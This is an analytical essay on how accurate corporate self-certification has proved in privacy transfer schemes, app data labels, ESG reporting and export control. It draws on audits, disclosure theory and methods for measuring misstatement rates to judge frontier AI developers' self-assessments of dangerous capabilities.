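# How Accurate Self-Certification Is in Privacy, ESG and Export Control, and What It Predicts for AI Developers' Self-Assessments

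## What self-certification is and who relies on it

Self-certification is a company's formal declaration that it meets a rule or standard, which regulators and customers accept without first examining the company. US companies that receive personal data from Europe can declare that they follow a set of privacy principles. Large companies calculate and publish their own greenhouse gas emissions, and exporters decide for themselves whether their goods need a government licence. Similarly, the companies that train the most capable AI models test their own models for abilities that could cause mass harm, then publish the conclusion. Privacy, emissions and export regulators have dealt with the question of how far to believe such reports for longer than anyone in AI, and their experience may help show what to expect from AI developers' self-assessments.

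### Declarations, assurance and inspection

*Conformity assessment* (2004), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for suppliers' own declarations, advises against the term "self-certification" to avoid confusion with the work of certification bodies. In ISO's vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), a "declaration" comes from the first party, meaning the organisation that provides the thing under review or is itself under review. "Certification" comes from a third party, which is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. ISO's worry is reasonable, since a customer who sees "certified" beside a company's name may well assume that another organisation certified it. The US government still uses "self-certification" for its data transfer scheme, and the term remains in common use.

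Self-assessment is the work behind the declaration, in which the company tests or reviews itself and draws the conclusion. The signed form looks the same whether the company's review was careful, cursory or never done. ISO therefore requires a supplier's declaration to be based on testing, measurement, auditing or inspection, and recommends that someone other than the signer review the results. Work by a consultant who acts for the company and under its control is still self-assessment, because ISO counts it as first-party.

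Assurance is an outside auditor's opinion on a company's report, usually bought by that company. According to the sustainability assurance standard reproduced by TaxGuru, assurance is meant to raise the confidence of readers other than the party responsible for the report. *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), from the Kenyan accountants' institute ICPAK, describes two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor carries out extensive procedures and concludes, in effect, that the report is right. For limited assurance, the auditor does less and concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest the report is wrong. A reader who sees only the word "assured" could easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance.

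In a government inspection, an official examines the company under legal powers. The company does not choose the examiner and usually pays no fee. These two facts distinguish inspection from assurance more clearly than the examiner's work does, since an auditor and an inspector may read the same files.

### Why governments rely on it

The most obvious reason to rely on self-certification is that the company already has the information. It knows what data it collects and what fuel it burns, while an official would have to ask. Officials' routine checks also reveal little about some activity. *Compliance visits explained* (2018), from the UK's export licensing body, the Export Control Joint Unit, gives an example. Customs officers can compare shipments with a licence that fixes a quantity and a value, but they cannot do this when the licence has no such limits or when a company sends technology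 electronically. Inspectors therefore visit the exporter and read its records.

Self-certification also spares regulators from having to inspect large numbers of organisations. By November 2026, more than 3,700 organisations had joined the Data Privacy Framework, the scheme for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Examining each one before admission and again every year would take many inspectors. British export inspectors, who deal with a narrower group of companies, already arrange most visits six to eight weeks ahead and warn that they can rarely move a date at short notice.

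Governments have also tried involving regulators earlier, with poor results. A 1995 EU directive placed a general duty on companies to notify data protection authorities when they processed personal data. The EU's legislators abolished that duty in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). They explained in its preamble that general notification had taken money and effort without always improving protection, and that scrutiny should concentrate on high-risk processing. Although this is the legislators' own case for their reform, it is decent evidence that general notification worked poorly. It is little evidence of how well companies judge themselves.

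Governments short of inspectors could use private auditors instead of relying on self-certification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that governments should not be the only source of expertise and capacity for overseeing AI. It concludes that private auditors with access to confidential information should do the checking, at a cost that rises with the level of confidence sought. Self-certification is cheaper, but how much accuracy governments give up for the saving is an empirical question.

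### Claim, evidence, check, consequence

In every system of self-certification, a company makes a claim and holds some evidence for it, someone may check the claim, and the company faces some consequence if the claim proves false.

The claim has to be specific enough that it could be shown to be false. ISO asks a supplier to name the issuer, the object of the declaration, the exact requirements, the date, the person who signs and any limit on validity. ISO uses "verification" for confirming that a claim about past events or results is true, such as a company's statement of its emissions for last year, and "validation" for confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible. A buyer's promise about what it will do with a machine tool and a developer's statement that a model will be safe once released are both claims about the future, so no check made on the day of the statement can show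 them to be true.

The company usually keeps the evidence. Regulators may have a right to see it on request, but the public mostly sees only the claim. Evidence also goes out of date, so ISO expects the issuer to reconsider its declaration when the product's design, the standard or the company's ownership changes, or when new information casts doubt on the declaration.

The system accepts a company's declaration before anyone checks it, and a check may never happen. A complaint, an inspector's view of the risk or a fixed schedule can trigger one. The checker may examine the thing the declaration describes or only the company's paperwork about it. Paperwork-only checks are far more common in privacy and export control than an outsider might expect.

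The consequence may be removal from a list, a warning letter, a fine or a prosecution. It generally has to come from another body of law because, as ISO notes, a statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee by itself. A missing step also weakens the others, since heavy penalties have little effect if nobody checks the claim, and checking achieves little if the claim is too vague to be found false.

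### Privacy

The GDPR governs how organisations handle personal data in the EU. Under its accountability principle, organisations, not the authorities, must demonstrate compliance, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Accountability obligation*. The Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *The accountability principle* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. A company must keep records of its processing and hand them over on request. Where processing is likely to pose a high risk to people, it must also carry out a data protection impact assessment. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company cannot reduce, it must consult the regulator before it starts processing. Because the company's own assessment triggers this consultation, a company that underrates the risk has no reason to consult the regulator. The rules may soon change. On 21 October 2026 the member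 states' governments agreed a negotiating position on simplifying them, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

Transatlantic transfers of personal data rest on self-certification in the strict sense. A US Department of Commerce notice in the Federal Register, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), describes the procedure. A US organisation publishes a privacy policy in line with the framework's principles, publicly commits to following them, and has an authorised person submit a form through the department's website. The department then adds the organisation to a public list, which lets it receive personal data from Europe. The organisation must certify again each year. The department estimates that the paperwork alone takes an average of 40 minutes per response. According to *Data Privacy Framework (DPF) Principles*, from the US non-profit BBB National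 Programs, the organisation should support its certification with either a documented internal self-assessment or a review by an outside verifier, whichever it chooses.

The department has promised continuing compliance reviews. It requires a company to complete a detailed questionnaire after a specific and serious complaint, poor answers to the department's enquiries, or credible evidence of a breach, so even this check begins with another self-report. Joining is voluntary, but a company that joins is bound by its promise to comply, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can treat breaking it as a deceptive practice. Few complaints are likely to reach the FTC. At the conference Duball covered, Alex Greenstein, the framework's director at the Department of Commerce, said that a complaint goes first to the company, then to an independent dispute body and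 then to binding arbitration.

The framework's legal future is uncertain. European courts struck down both of its predecessors, and an appeal against the current one is pending. That appeal concerns American intelligence gathering and the court that hears complaints about it, not whether companies' declarations are true. A newer dispute, over the FTC's independence, is more relevant to self-certification. After the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause, Europe's data protection authorities asked the European Commission to review the framework, which explicitly refers to that independence. Officials on both sides say that enforcement has not changed.

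### Environmental, social and governance reports

ESG disclosure means corporate reporting on environmental, social and governance matters, from greenhouse gas emissions to working conditions. EU law requires it of the largest companies. Since cuts that took effect in March 2026, these are companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. They follow common reporting standards but still make several decisions that shape the result. The most important is the judgment of materiality, in which each company decides which topics matter enough to report.

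The European Commission's July 2026 revision, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), widens that discretion for reports from the 2027 financial year. It lets a company count emissions either from the operations it controls financially or from those it runs day to day. If one company has financial control of a power plant and another operates it, the plant's emissions can appear in the first company's total, the second's, both or neither, depending on the method each has chosen. Companies may also leave out information that would seriously harm their commercial position. Two honest reports on similar businesses can therefore differ widely, so a low figure is not necessarily false.

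Unlike a privacy declaration, an EU sustainability report needs an outside opinion. The company's statutory auditor can give it, and member states may allow other firms to do so, according to WU Vienna's *Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD)*. The opinion need only provide limited assurance, and the EU has dropped its plan to move to reasonable assurance later. The company therefore still produces its own figures, and the paid outside check on them is light.

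### Export control

Governments restrict exports of weapons and of dual-use goods, which are civilian items with military uses. The exporter does much of the checking itself. It decides whether its product is on a published control list, works out which licence applies, and collects signed undertakings from the buyer or end user. In Britain some licences are open, which means a company registers for one and then decides whether its terms cover each shipment.

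The Export Control Joint Unit inspects companies that hold such licences. According to its guidance, the inspector asks the company for a list of its transactions, picks several and reads the supporting documents. This method is well suited to finding a missing undertaking or a destination that the licence does not allow. It is weaker at checking how the company classified its goods, on which every later decision depends. Inspectors are not technical officers and cannot rule on whether a classification is correct, though they may point out items that look controlled. The list might also omit shipments that the company wrongly believed needed no licence.

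Companies that fail an inspection receive a warning letter and a repeat visit, and the inspectors inform the customs authority. The senior person responsible for compliance can be liable if a prosecution follows.

### Frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues count systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the state of the art. These companies test for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause mass harm, such as help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks or automated AI research. A developer's safety framework is a published policy that names the capabilities the developer tests for and the capability threshold for each, which is the level at which stronger safeguards apply. The developer reports its test results and its conclusion about risk in a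 system card or risk report.

AI developers' self-assessments include all four steps, some only in outline. A developer may claim that a model falls below a threshold or that its safeguards are adequate. Most of the evidence is confidential, partly because details of a weapons test could help an attacker. Some developers admit outside testers, but Brundage and colleagues found that they usually do so under private contracts and can strongly influence what the testers examine, when they examine it and what they publish. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. These cases show that outside testing can catch problems a developer missed, but not how often developers miss them. Brundage and colleagues also describe the standard of care for deploying such systems as unsettled, so a developer cannot be sure what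 consequences it would face for a wrong conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues doubt self-assessment in AI because developers do not fully understand the risks of their own systems and have a commercial interest in releasing them. More care by developers would help with only the first problem. Brundage and colleagues also say that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the track record in other industries. The strength of their argument for outside audits depends on what that track record is.

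## Why self-reports misstate and how misstatement is counted

A misstatement is a declaration that differs from the facts, whether through error, omission or intent. The record from privacy, emissions and export control helps to predict AI developers' accuracy only if their misstatements have similar causes. Different causes need different remedies: a heavy fine may discourage a company from lying, but it will not give the company accurate data on its own factories' emissions. Published misstatement rates also differ in what they count, so they may not be comparable.

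### Four causes

A company may misreport because it doesn't know its own operations. A retailer could declare that its app shares no personal data because nobody there knows what the app's third-party advertising code sends out. Not knowing the rules can also lead to misreporting. *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting* (Brehm and Hamilton, 1996) studied Minnesota facilities that failed to report to the Toxics Release Inventory, the US government's register of toxic releases, in 1991. Signs that a firm was unaware of the requirement explained violations better than signs of evasion. The violators tended to be small facilities that released or transferred small amounts.

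Ambiguous rules cause misstatements even at companies that know the facts. Suppose a rule requires companies to report "significant" spills. A plant manager leaves out a 500-litre spill, and an inspector thinks it should have been reported. They agree on what happened, so whether the report is false depends on whose reading of "significant" a court would accept.

In selective reporting, everything the company says is true, but it leaves out the unfavourable part. The University of Arkansas' *Accounting Study Reveals Firms' Failure to Disclose Environmental Sanctions* describes accounting researcher Andrea Romi's work on penalties imposed by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 1996 and 2006. Companies often failed to disclose these penalties when required to. Whether they disclosed varied with the size of the penalty and their environmental performance, which suggests that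 they were not simply forgetting.

Deliberate falsehood is the cause of misstatement that makes the news. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut emissions only during the test. In April 2016 Mitsubishi Motors announced that it had supplied inaccurate fuel consumption data on 625,000 cars, a case that *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior* discusses alongside Volkswagen's.

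Internal records are the best evidence for telling these causes apart. If an engineer's email gives the correct figure and the company published another, ignorance is an implausible explanation. A product that performs well only under test conditions is also unlikely to do so by accident. A researcher can test whether a rule is ambiguous by giving the same facts to several competent reviewers and comparing their answers. Detecting selective reporting requires a full list of what the company could have reported. Romi could study it because the EPA had its own record of the penalties.

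Without such evidence, the direction of the errors gives some indication of their cause. Careless mistakes should go in both directions, so errors that nearly all favor the company suggest that incentives played a part. They do not prove that anyone lied, because a company that double-checks embarrassing figures but not favorable ones will also make errors in its own favor.

### When honesty pays

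Deliberate misreporting can be treated as a bet. The company gains an amount g if it misreports, and with probability p the authorities find out and it pays a penalty F. A self-interested company that cares only about its average result will report honestly if

g < p × F.

The gain includes any advantage from selling a product sooner, and the penalty includes lost customers as well as fines.

A hypothetical chemicals company would save $200,000 by falsely declaring that it monitors a chimney. The regulator inspects one company in ten, and an inspection exposes half of all false declarations, so p, the chance of being caught, is 5%. With a penalty of $3 million, the expected cost of lying is $150,000, which is less than the gain, so the company lies. If the regulator doubles the number of inspections, the expected cost rises to $300,000 and honesty becomes the better choice. Raising the penalty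 above $4 million would also work, without extra inspectors. However, courts may refuse to impose very large penalties for small offences, and a company cannot pay more than it has. The company also acts on its own estimate of p, which may be close to zero if it has never met an inspector.

The condition hardly applies to honest mistakes, since a company that believes its declaration isn't deciding whether to lie. Penalizing any false declaration, even an unknowing one, gives the company a reason to check its operations more carefully. Penalizing only declarations the company knows are false may discourage checking, because a company that doesn't check is less likely to learn that its declaration is false.

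Authorities can also offer leniency to offenders who confess. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Kaplow and Shavell add this option to a standard model of law enforcement, in which the authorities catch offenders only some of the time. They find that the authorities save money because they do not have to detect people who confess, and that offenders bear less risk because they swap an uncertain penalty for a certain one.

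Once a company has misreported, it will confess if the reduced penalty for confessing is lower than p × F. In the example with doubled inspections, p × F is $300,000, so a reduced penalty of $290,000 will bring confessions and still deter the false declaration, which gains the company only $200,000. A penalty of $150,000 will also bring confessions, but the company can skip the monitoring, confess, pay and end up $50,000 ahead, unless the regulator also takes back the gain. The safe offer is therefore just under the expected penalty. It may still look very generous to the public, since $290,000 is less than a tenth of the full $3 million.

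This works only if the regulator keeps looking for companies that stay silent. If inspections stop because confessions are coming in, p falls and companies have less reason to confess.

### When silence counts as bad news

Some economists have argued that companies will reveal the truth even when no law requires it, as long as they cannot lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Understating the number never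 helps the seller, so the seller reveals it.

This outcome is called unravelling. The company with the best result discloses it to stand out. The best of the companies still silent then has the same reason to disclose, and this repeats until only the worst company is left, with nothing to gain by disclosing.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves buyers with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would. If vague reports raised buyers' opinion of some products above what the data supported, no other reports would offset the error, and their average opinion would be too high. But buyers who understand his strategy are right on average, so he gains nothing by concealing data.

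If companies' self-reports met the same conditions, disclosure rules would hardly be needed. The first condition is that outsiders can verify claims. Grossman limits this part of his argument to statements that a third party can easily check afterwards, such as the weight of a diamond. Patients can't readily check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A bad doctor can make the same claim just as easily, so patients can't use it to tell good doctors from bad ones.

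Grossman's partial answer for such cases is a warranty. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can tell when it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdown can substitute for a verifiable claim about quality. A seller who offers less than a full warranty gives buyers reason to suspect that the car is poor. Warranties help less when the harm is rare, slow to appear or too large for the seller to pay for.

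Outsiders must also know what the company knows. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information whose release would move the share price but not affect the firm's future earnings. According to Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter's *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, one of his explanations is that a manager may have no information and cannot prove it. Managers with good news then disclose it, while those with bad news stay silent and are mistaken for managers who have no information.

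Suppose, as an invented example, that 120 companies each have a safety score, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. Thirty have never run the test, and outsiders cannot tell which. If outsiders believed that every tested company publishes its score, they would assume that silent companies average 50, and tested companies scoring below 50 would withhold their scores. Outsiders would then lower their estimate for silent companies, and some of those companies would start publishing again. The process stops at a score of about 33. Thirty tested companies score below that and stay silent, as do the 30 untested companies. The silent tested companies average about 17 and the untested ones 50, so the overall average for silent companies is about 33, and no tested company gains by changing its choice. If only one company in nine were untested, the cut-off would fall to 25.

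An AI developer that publishes nothing about a dangerous capability might likewise have found something worrying or never have tested for it. Readers who don't know which will judge a developer too leniently if it found something worrying and too harshly if it never tested.

The same problem arises when outsiders know that a company has evidence but not how much. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of an investment manager who hides early low returns by claiming a shorter trading record. Milgrom mentions, but does not analyse, a seller whose quantity of data nobody can verify. He does analyse a seller who reports only the most favourable results because the buyer can take in only a limited number. A sensible buyer assumes that the omitted results are no better than the worst one reported, but a reader who does not know that anything is missing cannot make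 this correction.

A company may also stay silent because disclosure is costly, for instance if it would reveal trade secrets, rather than because its results are bad. Theorists disagree about how high the cost must be to prevent full disclosure. In the model in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), where the hidden fact is the age of a piece of information, any certification cost prevents it. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) find that full disclosure can occur despite positive costs, especially when extreme outcomes are fairly common or the cost varies. In their model, lower costs and greater uncertainty about the underlying facts both increase disclosure.

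Experiments suggest that many readers are less suspicious of silence than this argument assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Regulators rarely get quick feedback, so they may make the same mistake, although playing a laboratory game is very different from reading a company's report.

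A company can also decide how much to find out. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) shows that, when evidence is expensive to gather, a company may gather less if outsiders can watch the process, because it can then commit itself to knowing less. The model leaves out falsified and hidden evidence, and including them could change the result. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that companies will always test more when their testing process is visible. Requiring a company to publish every test it runs could also reduce testing if the company remains free to run fewer tests.

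### Measuring the rate

Calculating a misstatement rate requires comparing what companies report with evidence about the same facts that does not come from the companies. An aircraft that measures methane over a gas field on one afternoon does not measure the field's annual emissions, so its figure may differ from the company's annual figure only because that afternoon was unusual.

The researcher then has to choose a tolerance, the largest gap that still counts as agreement. If a company reports 100 tonnes and the independent figure is 115, the report fails at a 10% tolerance and passes at 20%. The tolerance should be at least as wide as the independent measurement's own error, or honest companies will appear to misstate.

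The definition of wrongdoing can change the rate just as much. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in any year. Starling Insights' *How Common is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) reports that the same researchers put the share of companies that materially misstate their accounts at 41%. A writer can therefore make companies look more or less honest by choosing which figure to cite.

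The misstatement rate also depends on the unit counted. Imagine 100 companies that each file four reports a year, with 25 items in each report. Reviewers find 200 false items, spread over 80 reports from 40 companies. The misstatement rate is then 2% of items, 20% of reports or 40% of companies. None of these figures measures how serious the errors are. In financial accounts, *Fraud Power Laws* finds that the largest 20% of detected misstatements make up 92% of the total misstated amount. Most of the Minnesota violators failed to report only small amounts, so a count of offending facilities would exaggerate the quantity of toxins that went unreported.

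The hardest problem is usually the selection effect, the distortion that arises when the cases checked are not a random sample. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have made a false declaration, a true rate of 10%. Inspectors follow up complaints, visit 50 companies and find 25 false declarations, which suggests a rate of 50%. Prosecutors take on the five clearest cases and win them all, so counting convictions would give a rate of 0.5%. Targeted inspections generally overstate the true rate because inspectors go where they expect trouble, although they could understate it if inspectors miss most of the false declarations. Prosecutions understate it because each case needs detection, proof and a prosecutor with time to bring it.

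The simplest remedy is to check companies at random. Where nobody has done so, researchers can sometimes use an event that suddenly increased scrutiny. Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, after which its former clients were examined much more closely. From the frauds this exposed, they estimate that only about one-third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. Their 10% rate (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%) accounts for the undetected two-thirds. They describe their estimate of the undetected share as a lower bound, which makes sense because even close scrutiny misses some fraud. The method depends on the extra cases having come from closer examination, not from an increase in fraud.

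A violation enters the records only if the rule covered the facility, the facility broke it and somebody noticed. Brehm and Hamilton addressed this selection with a statistical model that estimates coverage, violation and detection together, to avoid mistaking facilities that are easy to catch for facilities that are likely to offend. Their estimates depend on how well the model describes detection, so they are weaker evidence than a random check would be.

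### What a check leaves behind

Even a random check misses some false claims, so it understates how many there are. If a share b of all claims is false and the check catches a share s of those, it finds only bs. If a regulator's check catches half of all false claims and finds that 15% of claims are false, the regulator should estimate that about 30% are false.

For someone deciding whether to believe a company, the more useful number is the share of false claims among those that pass:

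b(1 − s) / (1 − bs).

The numerator is the number of false claims the check missed, and the denominator is the number of claims it let through. With 1,000 claims, b = 0.3 and s = 0.5, there are 300 false claims and the check catches 150. That leaves 850 claims, of which 150, or about 18%, are false. Catching half the false claims therefore cuts the reader's risk of believing one by less than half, from 30% to about 18%. If the check caught 90%, the false share would fall to about 4%.

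The formula assumes that the check never rejects a true claim. If the check rejected a tenth of the true claims in this example, 630 true claims would remain beside the 150 false ones, and the false share would rise to about 19%.

s also has to account for claims that nobody examines. If inspectors look at one claim in ten and catch half the false ones they see, s is only 0.05, and about 29% of surviving claims are false, barely below the original 30%. Inspections this rare can still be worthwhile if the threat of inspection deters companies from making false claims, which lowers b, but a claim's survival gives a reader very little reason to trust it.

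A second check helps most when it uses different evidence. If such a check catches half of the 150 false claims that the first one missed, 75 false claims remain among 775, or just under 10%. A second inspector who reads the same paperwork as the first may well miss the same false claims, and the share would stay close to 18%.

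## Declaring privacy compliance: transfer frameworks, app labels and consent

Outsiders can test privacy declarations more easily than most self-reports. Anyone can look up whether a company that claims to belong to a transfer scheme is still on the public list, and a researcher with a phone can watch what data an app sends. Researchers have done both for thousands of companies and apps. In one case they checked every entry on a list, so the choice of sample could not bias the result. Their results give a fairly good picture of how often published declarations are wrong, but reveal much less about what companies do with personal data once they hold it.

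### Safe Harbor

Safe Harbor, the first scheme for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States, began in November 2000. The Future of Privacy Forum (2013), a Washington think tank, describes a procedure much like that of today's Data Privacy Framework. Companies had to publish a privacy policy based on seven principles and declare their compliance to the US Department of Commerce every year. A company that published no policy broke the scheme's rules, but it was also harder to prosecute because the FTC's power depended on a public promise.

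*The US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2008) reports an audit by Galexia, an Australian privacy consultancy. Galexia downloaded the Safe Harbor list on 17 October 2008 and tested all 1,597 entries against the scheme's most basic requirements, removing those that failed at each step.

| Reason for removal | Entries removed | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate or test entry, or no personal data from Europe | 26 | 1,571 |
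| Certification had lapsed | 462 | 1,109 |
| Policy unreachable, or no mention of Safe Harbor in it | 184 | 925 |
| No information on an independent body for complaints | 279 | 646 |
| Complaints body too expensive for consumers | 107 | 539 |
| Named a privacy or complaints programme that had closed or that it did not belong to | 34 | 505 |
| Policy available only with a password or on request | 151 | 354 |
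| Unauthorised seal or false claim of official certification | 6 | 348 |

The 348 companies that passed were 22% of the entries, but the fairer figure is 31% of current members. Some of Galexia's tests involved judgment. It failed companies that sent complaints to the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators charged $120 to $1,200 an hour for at least four hours. Few consumers would pay that to pursue a minor privacy complaint, but these companies had at least named a complaints body. Even without the tests for cost and for policies kept off the open web, at most 606 of the 1,109 current members would have passed, so at least 45% failed a more clear-cut test.

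Galexia checked only one of the seven principles, on enforcement and complaints, so a fuller audit would probably have failed more companies. Galexia also read only what companies had published, and the quality of a company's policy may not have matched how carefully it handled data.

Another 206 organisations falsely claimed on their websites to be members. More than half of these claims were over a year out of date, and the oldest dated from June 2003. If all 206 had once been among the 462 lapsed entries, about 45% of lapsed members were still advertising their membership. A company could make a false claim just by not renewing and leaving the old statement on its website. Many probably forgot, but the mistake always favoured the company, which kept whatever trust the statement earned. Connolly found no sign that the authorities had acted on any of these claims. The department's own publicity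 had a similar flaw. In October 2008 it said nearly 1,700 organisations had certified, about 600 more than were current members.

Some companies also made self-certification look like official approval. Twenty-four said the Department of Commerce or the EU had certified them, although no official had examined their practices. Others made their own seals with graphics software. The department had recently issued a genuine mark for members' websites, but only 13 of the 26 organisations displaying it met Galexia's basic requirements.

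Many policies were faulty because companies had copied them. Connolly found a common template that told dissatisfied customers to contact their local data protection authority "for further information" and named no independent complaints body. A company that used this text was in breach from the day it joined, probably without knowing it. An official who read the policy would have noticed, but nobody seems to have read even the forms closely. In 208 entries, the answer about cooperating with European authorities was still the form's default text, "select appropriate response". European Commission reviews in 2002 and 2004 had already found similar faults, and the 2004 review reported that fewer than half of members posted policies reflecting all seven principles.

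The Future of Privacy Forum, whose advisory board included corporate privacy professionals, defended the scheme in 2013. By then more than 4,000 companies had signed up. The Forum's own research confirmed that many companies implied they were still members after their certification had lapsed. It argued that this mattered less than critics thought, because the FTC could still pursue these companies for mishandling data while they claimed membership, and because nobody had shown that they were moving European data without adequate protection. It also pointed out that most members offered free arbitration and that the FTC had brought ten cases on its own initiative, even though European authorities had referred few complaints.

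It's true that an expired certificate isn't evidence of mishandled data, but nobody had checked how these lapsed members handled data, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring. The forum's evidence of careful compliance came from interviews with executives and case studies of Intel, Ancestry.com and Procter & Gamble, which are unlikely to be typical of 4,000 companies. Ten cases in 13 years is also very little enforcement. Even if all ten had targeted companies among Galexia's 206 false claimants, the FTC would have acted against fewer than one in twenty of them.

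### Privacy Shield and the Data Privacy Framework

The European Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) attributes both rulings to American surveillance law and the lack of judicial remedies in the United States. The poor accuracy of companies' declarations did not end either scheme or deter companies from joining the next one. IAPP's *European Commission report reviews progress of EU-US DPF* puts membership at 2,400 under Privacy Shield and more than 2,800 at the Data Privacy Framework's first review in 2024. The Framework's membership has since passed 3,700.

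Besides sending questionnaires, the Department of Commerce can now spot-check members and search the internet for false claims of membership. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)451* (2024), published with its review of the framework's first year, the department had relied mainly on ad hoc web searches and checks of news and social media. It reported no compliance problems.

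Given how many problems Galexia found in 2008, this could mean that the department had become much better at screening applicants. It had spent the year building its certification process, including new software. It could also mean that the department did not look very hard. If 10% of members had faulty declarations, and the department examined 20 members at random and noticed half the faults it came across, it would still have a 36% chance of finding nothing. Ad hoc searches are also a poor way to find policies that omit a complaints body, because someone has to read the policy to notice the omission.

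Complaints are unlikely to make up for weak checks. The framework's director told the conference that Duball covered that a company would have to admit "some fairly serious malfeasance" before a complaint reached the FTC. The complaints system therefore mostly settles individual disputes, and the authorities will learn little from it about how many declarations are false.

The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework remains in force. The EU's General Court dismissed a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe on 3 September 2025, and he appealed on 31 October, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). The Court of Justice had not ruled by November 2026. A second challenge may follow from the US Supreme Court's decision of 29 June 2026 on the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners. Max Schrems brought the cases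 that ended both earlier schemes. His campaign group, noyb, counts 259 places where the European Commission's decision approving the framework relies on the FTC, and it wants the Commission to withdraw that decision. Schrems was drafting a new complaint in August but had not filed it by mid-November. A Commission official described the matter as under "ongoing assessment".

The dispute over the FTC's independence matters legally but may have little effect on the accuracy of companies' self-certifications. An independent FTC brought ten Safe Harbor cases in 13 years, so companies already had little reason to fear enforcement.

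### What apps do and what their developers declare

App developers also describe their own data practices. Since July 2022, Google has required every developer on Google Play, its Android app store, to complete a form listing the data each app collects and shares. Google displays the answers as a "Data Safety" label, which users can read before installing the app. Google forbids misleading or inaccurate statements about data practices and holds the developer responsible for the label's accuracy.

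In *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (2024) compared these labels with what apps did. They chose up to 250 of the top free apps in each of 20 categories, 4,986 in all. After a trial in September 2022, they ran the full test in March, June and September 2023 on the apps still available, about 4,000 each time. Their software worked through each app's screens for five minutes on a real phone. It logged every call to an Android function that returns personal or device data, and it searched outgoing traffic for known values, including a name and email address invented for the test. Two researchers independently matched the Android functions to Google's label categories. They agreed completely on 82% of the functions and settled the rest with a third colleague.

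About 81% of apps had at least one discrepancy, and the share barely changed across the three rounds. In June 2023, 69.2% accessed data that the developer had not declared as collected. In March, 43.2% sent data that the developer had not declared as shared. An app with one missing category counts the same in these rates as an app with an empty label. On average, developers of apps with discrepancies had declared about 64% of the categories they should have. Around 13% of all apps tested had discrepancies and declared no data.

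Few developers corrected their labels. Between March and June, discrepancies disappeared from 81 apps and appeared in 72 that previously had none. The labels were public throughout, so publication alone was not enough to make developers fix them.

The researchers also traced which part of each app had requested the undeclared data. Third-party libraries, the ready-made code that developers add for advertising, analytics and similar functions, accounted for 59% of cases. The library involved in the most apps (1,163) was Google's own. A developer might not know what a library collects, but ignorance is a much weaker excuse for the other 41%, which came from the app's own code. That share may be slightly too high because the analysis software attributed any library it did not recognise to the developer.

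The 81% of developers with discrepancies may include some who complied with Google's rules. Google requires developers to declare data as "collected" only if it leaves the phone, but Arkalakis and colleagues counted any undeclared access. An app that reads the phone's location to centre a map, and never sends it anywhere, could therefore count as a discrepancy while complying with the rules. The researchers chose the stricter test because they think developers should declare all data that privacy law covers.

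The sharing figure has errors in both directions. The researchers missed some transfers because they could not detect data that an app had encrypted or heavily disguised. They may also have counted transfers that did not need to be declared, because Google exempts several kinds, including those to "service providers" and those to which the user has agreed. Some exemptions depend on what the recipient does with the data, which the traffic does not show.

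Arkalakis and colleagues tested 99 of Google's own apps by hand and found discrepancies in 47, none of them caused by third-party code. Google presumably understands both its code and its rules. It may have been careless, but it may also interpret its exemptions more broadly than the researchers do, in which case part of the 81% is a disagreement over what a label should contain.

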